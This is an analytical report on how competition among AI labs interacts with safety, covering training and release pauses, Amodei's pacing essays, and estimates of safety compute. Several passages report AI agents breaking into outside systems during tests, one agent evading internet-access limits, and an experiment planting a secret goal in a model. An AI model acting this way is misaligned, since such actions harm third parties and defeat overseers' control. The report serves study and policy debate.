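In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High for cyberattack. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the protections against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires at that level. The group also argued that OpenAI had broken Californian law, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous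 and that it had meant those protections only for models that can also work alone for long periods. It judged from indirect evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

OpenAI had been cautious about the first half of the question, since it treated the model as High without proof that it was. On the second half, it chose the reading of its rule that allowed the release. Whether that was a breach depends on the rule's wording. Neither the accusation nor the reply shows that a rival's launch was the reason.

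### Models held back without an incident

The longest early delays came when there was hardly any market to lose. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude for about six months because it was unsure whether such a new technology was safe. OpenAI was testing GPT-4 during much of the same period, but it also launched ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT was already famous when Claude came out the following March.

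By February 2025, the delay for safety testing had shortened to days. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

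Amodei called that delay painful. A week is a small loss, though he accepted it before anyone knew that the tests would end well.

Anthropic gave up far more with Mythos, its top model, which it held back from February to June 2026 because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei's later estimate that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, and nobody can check what the lead would have earned. Still, four months is a long time in a market where the leading model changes every few weeks. OpenAI later limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers, but that was a specialised product.

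### The pauses of August and September

From July 2026, several labs disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped several kinds of work:

| | What stopped | For how long | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning for models on their way to release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest planned run | A breach by its own agents, and a model nearing the Critical level |
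| **Anthropic, August** | Training in its riskier practice environments | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models |
| **OpenAI, September** | Most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had further safeguards | An agent evaded limits on internet access |
| **OpenAI, September** | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests |
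| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard, with no incident behind it |
| **Anthropic, November** | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Safeguards had to catch up |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Greg Brockman, the company's president, later said that OpenAI had suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Despite these disruptions, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run.

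Anthropic paused reinforcement learning only in the riskier practice environments, a narrower pause than some headlines suggested. A lab can do a lot of other training during such a pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a pause in training.

OpenAI's second pause covered much more than its first, and the company made its end depend on new safeguards rather than a date. OpenAI said in its 30 November statement that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it paused without knowing its rivals' standards. If this is accurate, OpenAI acted without the assurance about other companies that Anthropic's framework now requires for some delays.

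News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI gave up an improved product that it had planned to sell within weeks, though it could still offer GPT-6 Astra. It also had a commercial reason for caution, because few businesses want an agent that does things they haven't authorised. The decision is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's tolerance for unreliable agents than of how it would handle a model that obeyed its customers but endangered other people.

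### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, between OpenAI's two training pauses. He argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the summer's incidents showed what badly aligned agents might do once they became more capable. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about later dangers, but that an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

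The first essay committed Anthropic to much less than its title suggests. Amodei proposed three steps, but the company committed on its own only to the first, giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The other two, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, depended on others. He also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later without breaking any promise.

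*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The essay still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has a copy of the model.

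Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving its most sensitive training into restricted computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei promised to extend the delay if the work is not good enough by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

Under the other new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment. The wait is meant to give people time to examine each model before it helps build its successor.

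Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, which Amodei says has led to "costly delays". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company kept updating its Mythos and Fable models during the pause. It released new versions of both on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The pause has therefore applied to only some of what Anthropic could sell, and customers have continued to receive better models.

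### How much time did the delay buy?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival and lost six weeks of progress, its lead would fall by half.

Starting one training run six weeks late need not set progress back by six weeks, because researchers carry on with other work while the run waits. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model somewhat understates the effect.

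In the same forecast, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than the training delay, provided that Anthropic maintains it throughout the takeoff period, because it applies to every new model while the training delay happens once. The wait delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland stresses that the related estimates for a longer waiting period are very uncertain, and these surely are too. His group also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it was likely to find six weeks too short.

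Gan's model of the race gives a rough estimate of how much such delays reduce the company's chance of winning. If three labs are level and one reaches the end of takeoff six weeks late, its chance falls from 33% to about 31%. A delay of two or three days lowers it by less than a fifth of a percentage point. If Lifland is right, the training delay had little effect on the company's chance of winning for the same reason that it did little to slow AI down.

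Slowing AI down was only part of the aim, however. A model that starts training under better security is harder to steal, even if it reaches the same capability just three days late. Lifland's figures measure only how much the delay slowed Anthropic, and it may have done more to raise the company's minimum safety standard.

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, even if Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks of the year, it would still have made nearly 1.8 times as much progress as in the previous year.

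Outsiders cannot easily confirm that Anthropic delayed pretraining. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The best evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had recently postponed pretraining by more than a month and warned that safety measures could weaken its competitive position and reduce its revenue. A false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. The filing also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public.

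Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, which gives no sign that investors punished the company for the delay. The rise does not show that they welcomed it, because they could have read about the delay in October, and index funds had to buy the shares that day as the stock joined a set of global indexes.

### Did rivals slow down as well?

A company gives up much less by pausing if its competitors pause too. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic partly paused, restricting training within weeks of each other, and they had similar problems to fix. No public agreement linked the two decisions, and neither company could be sure how long the other would stop.

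Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to pause, and had newer models on sale by November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post about Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models launched between mid-October and 18 November. On this evidence, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while both of its main rivals were improving their products, and Anthropic put off its next training run while Google was launching models.

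Release dates are an imperfect guide to delays, because a company can sell a model it trained months ago while its current training is on hold. Google may have slowed work that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI, which has complained that it does not know its rivals' standards, does not know their schedules either.

The pauses count against the simplest prisoner's dilemma, but they don't refute the race models, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also hold back once the danger is high enough. Labs discovered that summer that their agents could break into other companies' systems, which would have raised anyone's estimate of the danger.

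Much of the restraint came after public failures. The August and September pauses followed incidents, and a company whose agents have just broken into another firm's systems has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about catastrophe. Public failures explain Anthropic's November delay less well, because Amodei says no incident or credible concern about one prompted it, though in September he had named the summer's incidents as one of his two reasons for slowing down. They explain the delays of Mythos and the first Claude least well, since both came before the July failures.

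Rivals quickly matched one of Anthropic's commitments. Altman agreed in September that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, and the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Two days after the essay, Altman disclosed that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as hoping that other labs would build on the practice.

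Amodei sees this kind of imitation as a race to the top. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice from a rival. Letting evaluators in means giving up some secrecy and accepting some inconvenience, which is easier than losing sales by holding back a finished model, and the commitment OpenAI promised to match within days was the one on evaluators. Even that promise has proved awkward to keep. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but reports that the labs have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

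## How could commercial revenue make an AI company safer?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that a lab must be large and close to the frontier to make AI safer, but they initially gave different reasons. When it created a for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money while still serving its mission. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) focuses mainly on access to frontier models. It says the need to do safety research on these models is a major reason Anthropic exists, but does not claim that sales would pay for that research.

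Anthropic's recent statements tie safety more closely to success. The company tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* describes the filing's central paradox as the claim that Anthropic must make AI more powerful to make it safer. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company has also said that "you can't do safety from second place".

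Commercial success could improve safety by paying for safety research, giving researchers advanced models to study, rewarding reliability, or letting a careful lab influence rivals and governments. These four arguments are independent of one another.

### Paying for the research

Frontier research needs expensive chips and staff. If a lab can raise more money from sales, or from investors who expect sales, than it could from donors, it can spend some of the extra money on safety.

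OpenAI's early donations fell far short of what it needed. Elon Musk suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment, but by OpenAI's account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. In 2017, its founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Two years later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised", according to Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019).

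This is good evidence that donations could not support a frontier lab, but OpenAI wanted the billions to build AGI, and safety was only one of its three main areas of work. It also did not plan to earn the money from customers. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and hoped to work out how to generate those returns once it had created safe AGI. It began selling access to GPT-3 the following year. According to *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, Altman later wrote that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort".

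Customers have paid for more of Anthropic's spending than investors have, by a rough count based on figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. By the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had spent about $9.4 billion more than it had earned since its founding. Its revenue since the start of 2025 was $20.9 billion.

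None of this ensures that the money reaches safety research. Anthropic tells investors that safety work is "resource-intensive", has unclear returns and competes with computing power and staff for limited funds, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The prospectus gives no safety budget. If a lab's safety research barely grew while its revenue multiplied, the funding argument would fail for that lab. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times that of a year earlier, so if it regularly published its safety spending, it would soon be clear whether that spending rises with revenue. Even if it does, spending on capability research may rise too, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more money for every lab makes AGI more dangerous when there are many labs.

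Amodei has described a surplus of speed rather than cash. On Anthropic's first day of trading, he compared AI's help with research to a car that used to go 60 miles per hour and can now go 200. He said Anthropic might drive at 90 and use the rest of the surplus to build its models properly, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. That would still be 50% faster than before. METR's estimate of a doubled pace would correspond to 120 miles per hour.

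### Access to the models that need study

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic gave several reasons to study the largest models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that convincing evidence of this could come only from work on them.

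Anthropic added that ordinary customer access is not enough. A customer can send a model text and read its answers, but cannot examine its internal calculations or freely retrain it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project that needed deeper access. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to give a version of Claude the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, then see whether standard training would remove it.

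A lab can have such access without selling anything. Anthropic trained its first Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Revenue matters here mainly because it can pay for the next training run, so this argument depends heavily on the funding argument.

Selling a model lets a company learn how it behaves in ordinary use, which private research cannot do. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may discover new abilities only after release, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Customers will try things that no tester thought of, and the company can correct what goes wrong. But customers and bystanders are exposed to faults before anyone knows about them.

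Outside researchers can also examine the internal workings of open-weight models and retrain them, and the best of these are only months behind the best closed models. A university could therefore do much of this work without competing to build frontier models, although it might lack the computing power for large experiments, and the gap between open and closed models may widen.

Researchers could test how much frontier access matters by checking how well safety methods developed on open or older models work on the newest closed ones. If they worked as well as methods developed inside frontier labs, a group that cared only about safety would have little reason to build frontier models. If the methods regularly failed on stronger models, Anthropic would have a much better case for building them.

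### Customers who want reliable models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety technique to become a product feature. People compare a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The company then used the technique to train ChatGPT.

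Anthropic thinks RLHF was safety research, but acknowledges that this is debated because RLHF also made models more valuable. Anthropic's later techniques built on RLHF, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model with AI feedback guided by written principles. Anthropic also hoped that profitable safety techniques would encourage other developers to invest in safety.

RLHF also shows the limits of this incentive, because it rewards answers that people like, and people can like flattery or confident mistakes. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to others.

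Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of destroying files worth $50,000 to the business that uses it. The business should be willing to pay up to $500 a year to remove that risk. Suppose the business's use of the agent also has a one-in-10-million chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs strangers $100 billion. Removing that risk is worth $10,000 a year to society, but a business that cares only about its own losses would pay almost nothing for it. The lab would therefore sell the first protection but have no commercial reason to build the second, which is worth 20 times as much.

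Legal liability could change this calculation by making the lab or its customer pay for the disaster. Without liability, harm to strangers affects revenue only indirectly, through lawsuits, lost reputation or new regulation. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) makes the related complaint that the prospectus discusses the dangers to shareholders at length but those to everyone else only briefly.

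Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. This shows strong demand for Claude, but businesses may buy it because it writes good software rather than for its safety. To measure demand for safety alone, a lab would have to test whether customers pay more for a version that differs only in how well it protects people other than the customer.

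The summer of 2026 provides a rougher test of how customers respond to safety failures, since agents from several labs, including Anthropic, broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 147% between the first and second quarters, but by only 45% between the second and third. Zvi attributes the weak third quarter mainly to Anthropic's disappointing models and a strong new one from OpenAI. If he is right, customers were reacting more to quality than to the break-ins, though quarterly totals can't separate the two effects.

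Some customers want fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Customer demand also seems to explain little about Anthropic's strict filters for biological requests. Amodei lists them among the safety choices that cost the company something, and Zvi agrees that the choices on the list had substantial costs. Customer demand is therefore a good explanation for why labs make models that follow instructions and avoid obvious mistakes, but a poor one for the precautions against catastrophe that safety frameworks are meant to guarantee.

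### Influence over rivals and governments

A successful lab might also raise standards elsewhere. Rivals that compete with it for staff and customers may copy its practices, and governments may listen to it because it knows the technology and matters to the economy. OpenAI made this claim about itself in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, writing that its leadership "can inspire other organizations to advance the mission too". Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei hoped Anthropic's growth would help him influence the industry's direction.

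Anthropic's 2023 essay barely explained how this would happen. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, complained in his notes on it that Anthropic had not discussed anyone's incentives, or why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published six months after the essay, gave rivals something definite to copy.

| | First published framework | Time after Anthropic's |
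|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | December 2023 | 3 months |
| **Google DeepMind** | May 2024 | 8 months |
| **Meta** | February 2025 | 17 months |
| **xAI (draft)** | February 2025 | 17 months |

OpenAI's framework was the closest match, since it too set conditions for stopping release or development. Google DeepMind also set capability thresholds, but it called its framework exploratory and planned to fully implement it only by early 2025.

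Governments were also pressing AI companies to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading labs to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework appeared days before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs in the month of the Paris summit, the deadline set in the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's example may have shaped these three documents and OpenAI's, but it is the most likely cause only of OpenAI's, which the British request could also explain.

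When Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, it counted other companies' early imitation of the policy as a success, but conceded that evidence of danger had not led governments and companies to act together. Several labs have also weakened their promises to pause, so the practice of publishing a framework has spread much better than the commitment to pause. The race-to-the-top claim would be more convincing if a rival had adopted an expensive restriction soon after Anthropic did, without a law or summit requiring it, and kept it when competition grew.

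A company can also use its political influence for its own benefit. Amodei points to his support for SB 53, the Californian law on frontier AI, and for controls on chip exports. But Nathan Calvin, a critic from the advocacy group Encode, points to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would override significant parts of state law. Zvi thought the draft was not clearly better than passing no bill. Governments also do not always welcome advice, and Anthropic warns investors that its positions on regulation could cause political backlash.

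The most serious objection is that a lab cannot gain this influence without joining the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, two teams take complete precautions when enmity is 1 and μ is 2. Adding a third team lowers everyone's safety level to two thirds and creates a 33% chance of disaster. To cancel that effect, the newcomer would have to reduce enmity by a third, perhaps by being so trustworthy that its rivals minded losing to it much less. The formula leaves out any safety techniques the newcomer might share, which would count in the newcomer's favour.

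Anthropic's history gives the objection some support. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, claims that the company's leaders led early investors and staff to believe that it would not push the frontier, and that it later did so with Claude 3 Opus and its successors. In 2023, Anthropic still wrote that it generally did not publish its capability research, to avoid speeding up progress. Zvi interprets the 2026 prospectus to mean that the business plan now rests on using AI to accelerate AI research, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. OpenAI and Google were already competing before Claude went on sale, so Anthropic did not start the race. But by autumn 2026, its Opus 5.5 was, in Zvi's view, clearly the best model available, which gave both rivals a strong reason to hurry.

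## How much money and computing power reaches safety research?

Labs publish very little about what they spend on safety research, so it is hard to check whether revenue pays for it. Anthropic's prospectus gives no safety budget. Most of the available figures are percentages of computing power, each measured against a different total.

### The published figures

The most useful figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Safety's share was 12% for research carried out by AI, so it must have been below 6% for the rest. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates the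 sample to 13–20 July and lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as examples of the safety work. Anthropic chose to measure computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

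Six per cent of Anthropic's research computing power is 3% of the company's total if research uses half of that total, or 4.5% if it uses three quarters. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* misses this distinction and reports that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring is also a different activity from research.

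In August 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring used 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If those models used a tenth of a lab's computing power, monitoring them would take another 2% of the lab's total. Detectors that use little computing power scan a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to AI agents for a closer look, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. Monitoring is a precaution with current models, so it can raise OpenAI's minimum safety standard without adding to its safety research.

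Two other disclosures describe changes rather than totals. OpenAI's stated shift of 5–10% of its computing power in 2026 does not show how much safety research had before or afterwards, and Anthropic's reassignment of about 100 technical staff has the same limitation. According to Zvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the reassignment involved roughly 2% of its workforce.

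| | Percentage | Of what | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, July 2026** | 6% | Computing power used for AI research in one week | Safety research |
| **Anthropic, July 2026** | 12% | Computing power used for research by AI itself in that week | Safety research |
| **OpenAI, August 2026** | About 20% | Computing power used to run the monitored models | Monitoring |
| **OpenAI, 2023** | 20% | Computing power secured by the date of the pledge | Alignment research over four years |

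### What became of OpenAI's 20% pledge

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites this as an early commitment of its kind. Because the pledge covered only computing power already secured, it was much smaller than a fifth of OpenAI's future computing power. If the company had secured 100 units when it made the pledge and then used 1,000 over the next four years, it could have kept its promise by giving the alignment team 20 units, or 2% of what it used.

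OpenAI seems not to have delivered even that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing budget never came close to the promised level and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Without figures from OpenAI, outsiders cannot tell how much less than promised the team received.

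The episode is poor evidence about revenue, because OpenAI's income was growing quickly at the time. The team struggled to get a share of resources the company already had.

### Has safety research grown with revenue?

The published data cannot show whether safety research has grown faster or slower than revenue at any frontier lab. Anthropic has disclosed figures for only one week, and a trend needs at least two comparable measurements. A single week may also be unusual, since a large training run could temporarily lower safety research's share.

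Anthropic's spending on computing power doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, as Gan notes from the prospectus, so it roughly quadrupled over the year. If safety's share of that spending had stayed the same, spending on computing power for safety would also have roughly quadrupled, far less than the 13-fold rise in revenue. To match revenue, safety's share would have had to more than triple, for example from just under 2% to 6%. Nobody outside the company knows what the share was in 2025.

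Zvi quotes a report that Anthropic spent more on computing power in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. If research used half of the computing power in the first half of 2026 and the July week was typical, safety research received at least $220 million worth in those six months. That would be a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the period, which was about $16 billion, or somewhat more if the company spent well over $7.3 billion on computing power. This rough estimate leaves out salaries.

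Safety research usually needs less computing power than training huge models does, a caveat that Infobae attributes to Anthropic. A lab with 1,000 researchers could have 200 of them working on safety and still use only 6% of its research computing power for it. Anthropic's 6% is therefore hard to compare with the best-known target, from Bengio and colleagues (2024), who called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets, which include salaries, to go to safety and ethical use. The equivalent share of Anthropic's budget could be much higher than 6%, and Anthropic could make the comparison possible by publishing it.

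### What counts as safety research?

Even in a complete set of accounts, the amount counted as safety research would depend on how the lab classifies its projects. Some safety work also makes models more capable or easier to sell, and reinforcement learning from human feedback did both.

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, showed how easily gains in capability can be mistaken for gains in safety. The researchers combined the results of dozens of language models on standard tests into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely the scores correlated with the models' results on safety tests. On many of the safety tests, more capable models did better, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing. Other tests showed different patterns, and on one that measures knowledge useful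 for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. The study covered tests rather than budgets, and its models are now old, but anyone who divides up a research budget also has to distinguish safety work from capability work.

Anthropic described its 6% figure as conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, under which any work that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. If a lab's research used 100 units of computing power, four might go to work that helps only safety, two to work that mainly helps safety but also improves capabilities, three to work that helps both equally, and 91 to everything else. Anthropic's rule would count six of those units as safety work, and the stricter rule would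 count four.

| Rule | Safety's share of research |
|---|---|
| **Only work with no benefit to capability** | 4% |
| **Work that helps safety more than capability** | 6% |
| **All work with a substantial benefit to safety** | 9% |

The lab's safety share more than doubles between the top row and the bottom one, though its researchers do exactly the same work.

The right rule for separating safety research from capability research depends on the purpose of the count. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that lawmakers or companies could use to limit capability research, and that would still work if companies relabelled their projects to get around it. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let useful capability research escape the limit. That is sensible for a limit, but it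 will tend to understate how much safety research a lab does. A lab that wants to advertise its safety spending has an incentive to overstate it.

Dean and Larsen propose that each company log its workloads, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks) and submit them to an outside auditor. The company would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had classed as having little effect on capabilities. In an invented example disclosure, 64% of computing power goes to capability research, 4% to other research and a separate 4% to filters against misuse. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to confirm a deep cut in capability research. But if the 6% is a share of all computing power, the error could be larger than the entire 4% that goes to other research in the example.

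### Who should give up the computing power?

To do more safety research at a given moment, a lab has to take computing power from customers or from capability research. Gan's allocation model compares how much danger each choice reduces per unit of service that customers lose.

The lab starts like those in Gan's race model, with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% serving customers, but it has no rivals making choices of their own. A regulator divides up the lab's computing power to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible without reducing service to customers by more than a fixed amount or delaying any advance in capability by more than 12 months.

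Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of the computing power behind it. In the main example, customers can lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during takeoff. If they supply all the extra computing power at a constant rate, their share, *i*, can fall until

√(*i*/0.45) = 1 − 0.115, which gives *i* = 0.352.

Customers then keep 35.2% of the computing power and safety research gets 14.8%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58% without delaying any new capability.

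If the regulator now wants slightly more safety research, it could take one more percentage point from capability research, which would delay the end of takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days. With Gan's numbers, the extra time for safety research outweighs the longer exposure to dangerous systems, so taking the point from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than taking it from customers.

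Slowing capability research also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will free up once takeoff is over. The wait for computing power hurts them a lot if they could use it immediately, but little if the equipment is unsuited to serving them.

| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Service lost | Hazard reduction per unit of service lost |
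|---|---|---|
| **Customers** | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| **Capability research, if customers can use all the released computing power** | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| **Capability research, if they can use none of it** | 0.37 | 0.111 |

In the middle row, customers would have 95% of the computing power after takeoff, with 5% left for safety research. In the bottom row, they would have 45%. Gan finds that taking the extra computing power from customers sacrifices as much as taking it from capability research when the end of takeoff would increase the flow of service to customers by 34.3%. Service grows with the square root of computing power, so customers' share would have to grow by a factor of 1.343², from 35.2% to 63.5%. If customers would get more than 63.5% after takeoff, taking the extra computing power from them sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. Below 63.5%, the reverse is true.

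### What the prospectus implies

The 63.5% threshold, which refers to the share of computing power that customers receive after takeoff, assumes that capability research starts with half of the lab's computing power. If capability research starts with more, losing one percentage point is a smaller proportional cut and causes less delay. If it starts with more than about 64%, then in Gan's model it is better to take the extra computing power from capability research, however much customers could use later.

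Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company may be above the 64% mark. By Gan's reading of the accounts, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its spending on computing power in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, so at least 62% and then at least 73% went to other uses. At the 2026 level, extra safety research at Anthropic would probably come at the expense of capability research.

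That conclusion is tentative, because the 73% also includes free users, the company's internal use of its models and some safety work. If those took more than nine percentage points, capability research would be below 64%. Estimates for other years are both above and below 64%. Gan cites figures for research of about 60% at Anthropic in 2025, and at OpenAI about 75% in 2024 and about 50% in 2025.

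The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. If twice the computing power were worth twice as much to them, the extra computing power for safety should come from serving customers, even if they could use none of what capability research releases later. If value grew only with the fourth root of computing power, some of it should come from capability research in every case. Gan assumes that value grows with the square root, but notes that short-run estimates of demand for language models imply a much faster decline in the value of extra service, which would favour cutting capability research.

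In the main example, the timing of safety research matters more than where its computing power comes from. If the lab starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and reduces that share in stages, the probability of catastrophe is 51%, compared with 58% if it does safety research at a constant rate. Customers lose the same total amount of service in both cases, and capabilities arrive on time. Early safety research takes less service away from customers because models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips, and what researchers learn protects against nearly all the danger still to come. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well reduces the probability further, but by less than one percentage point.

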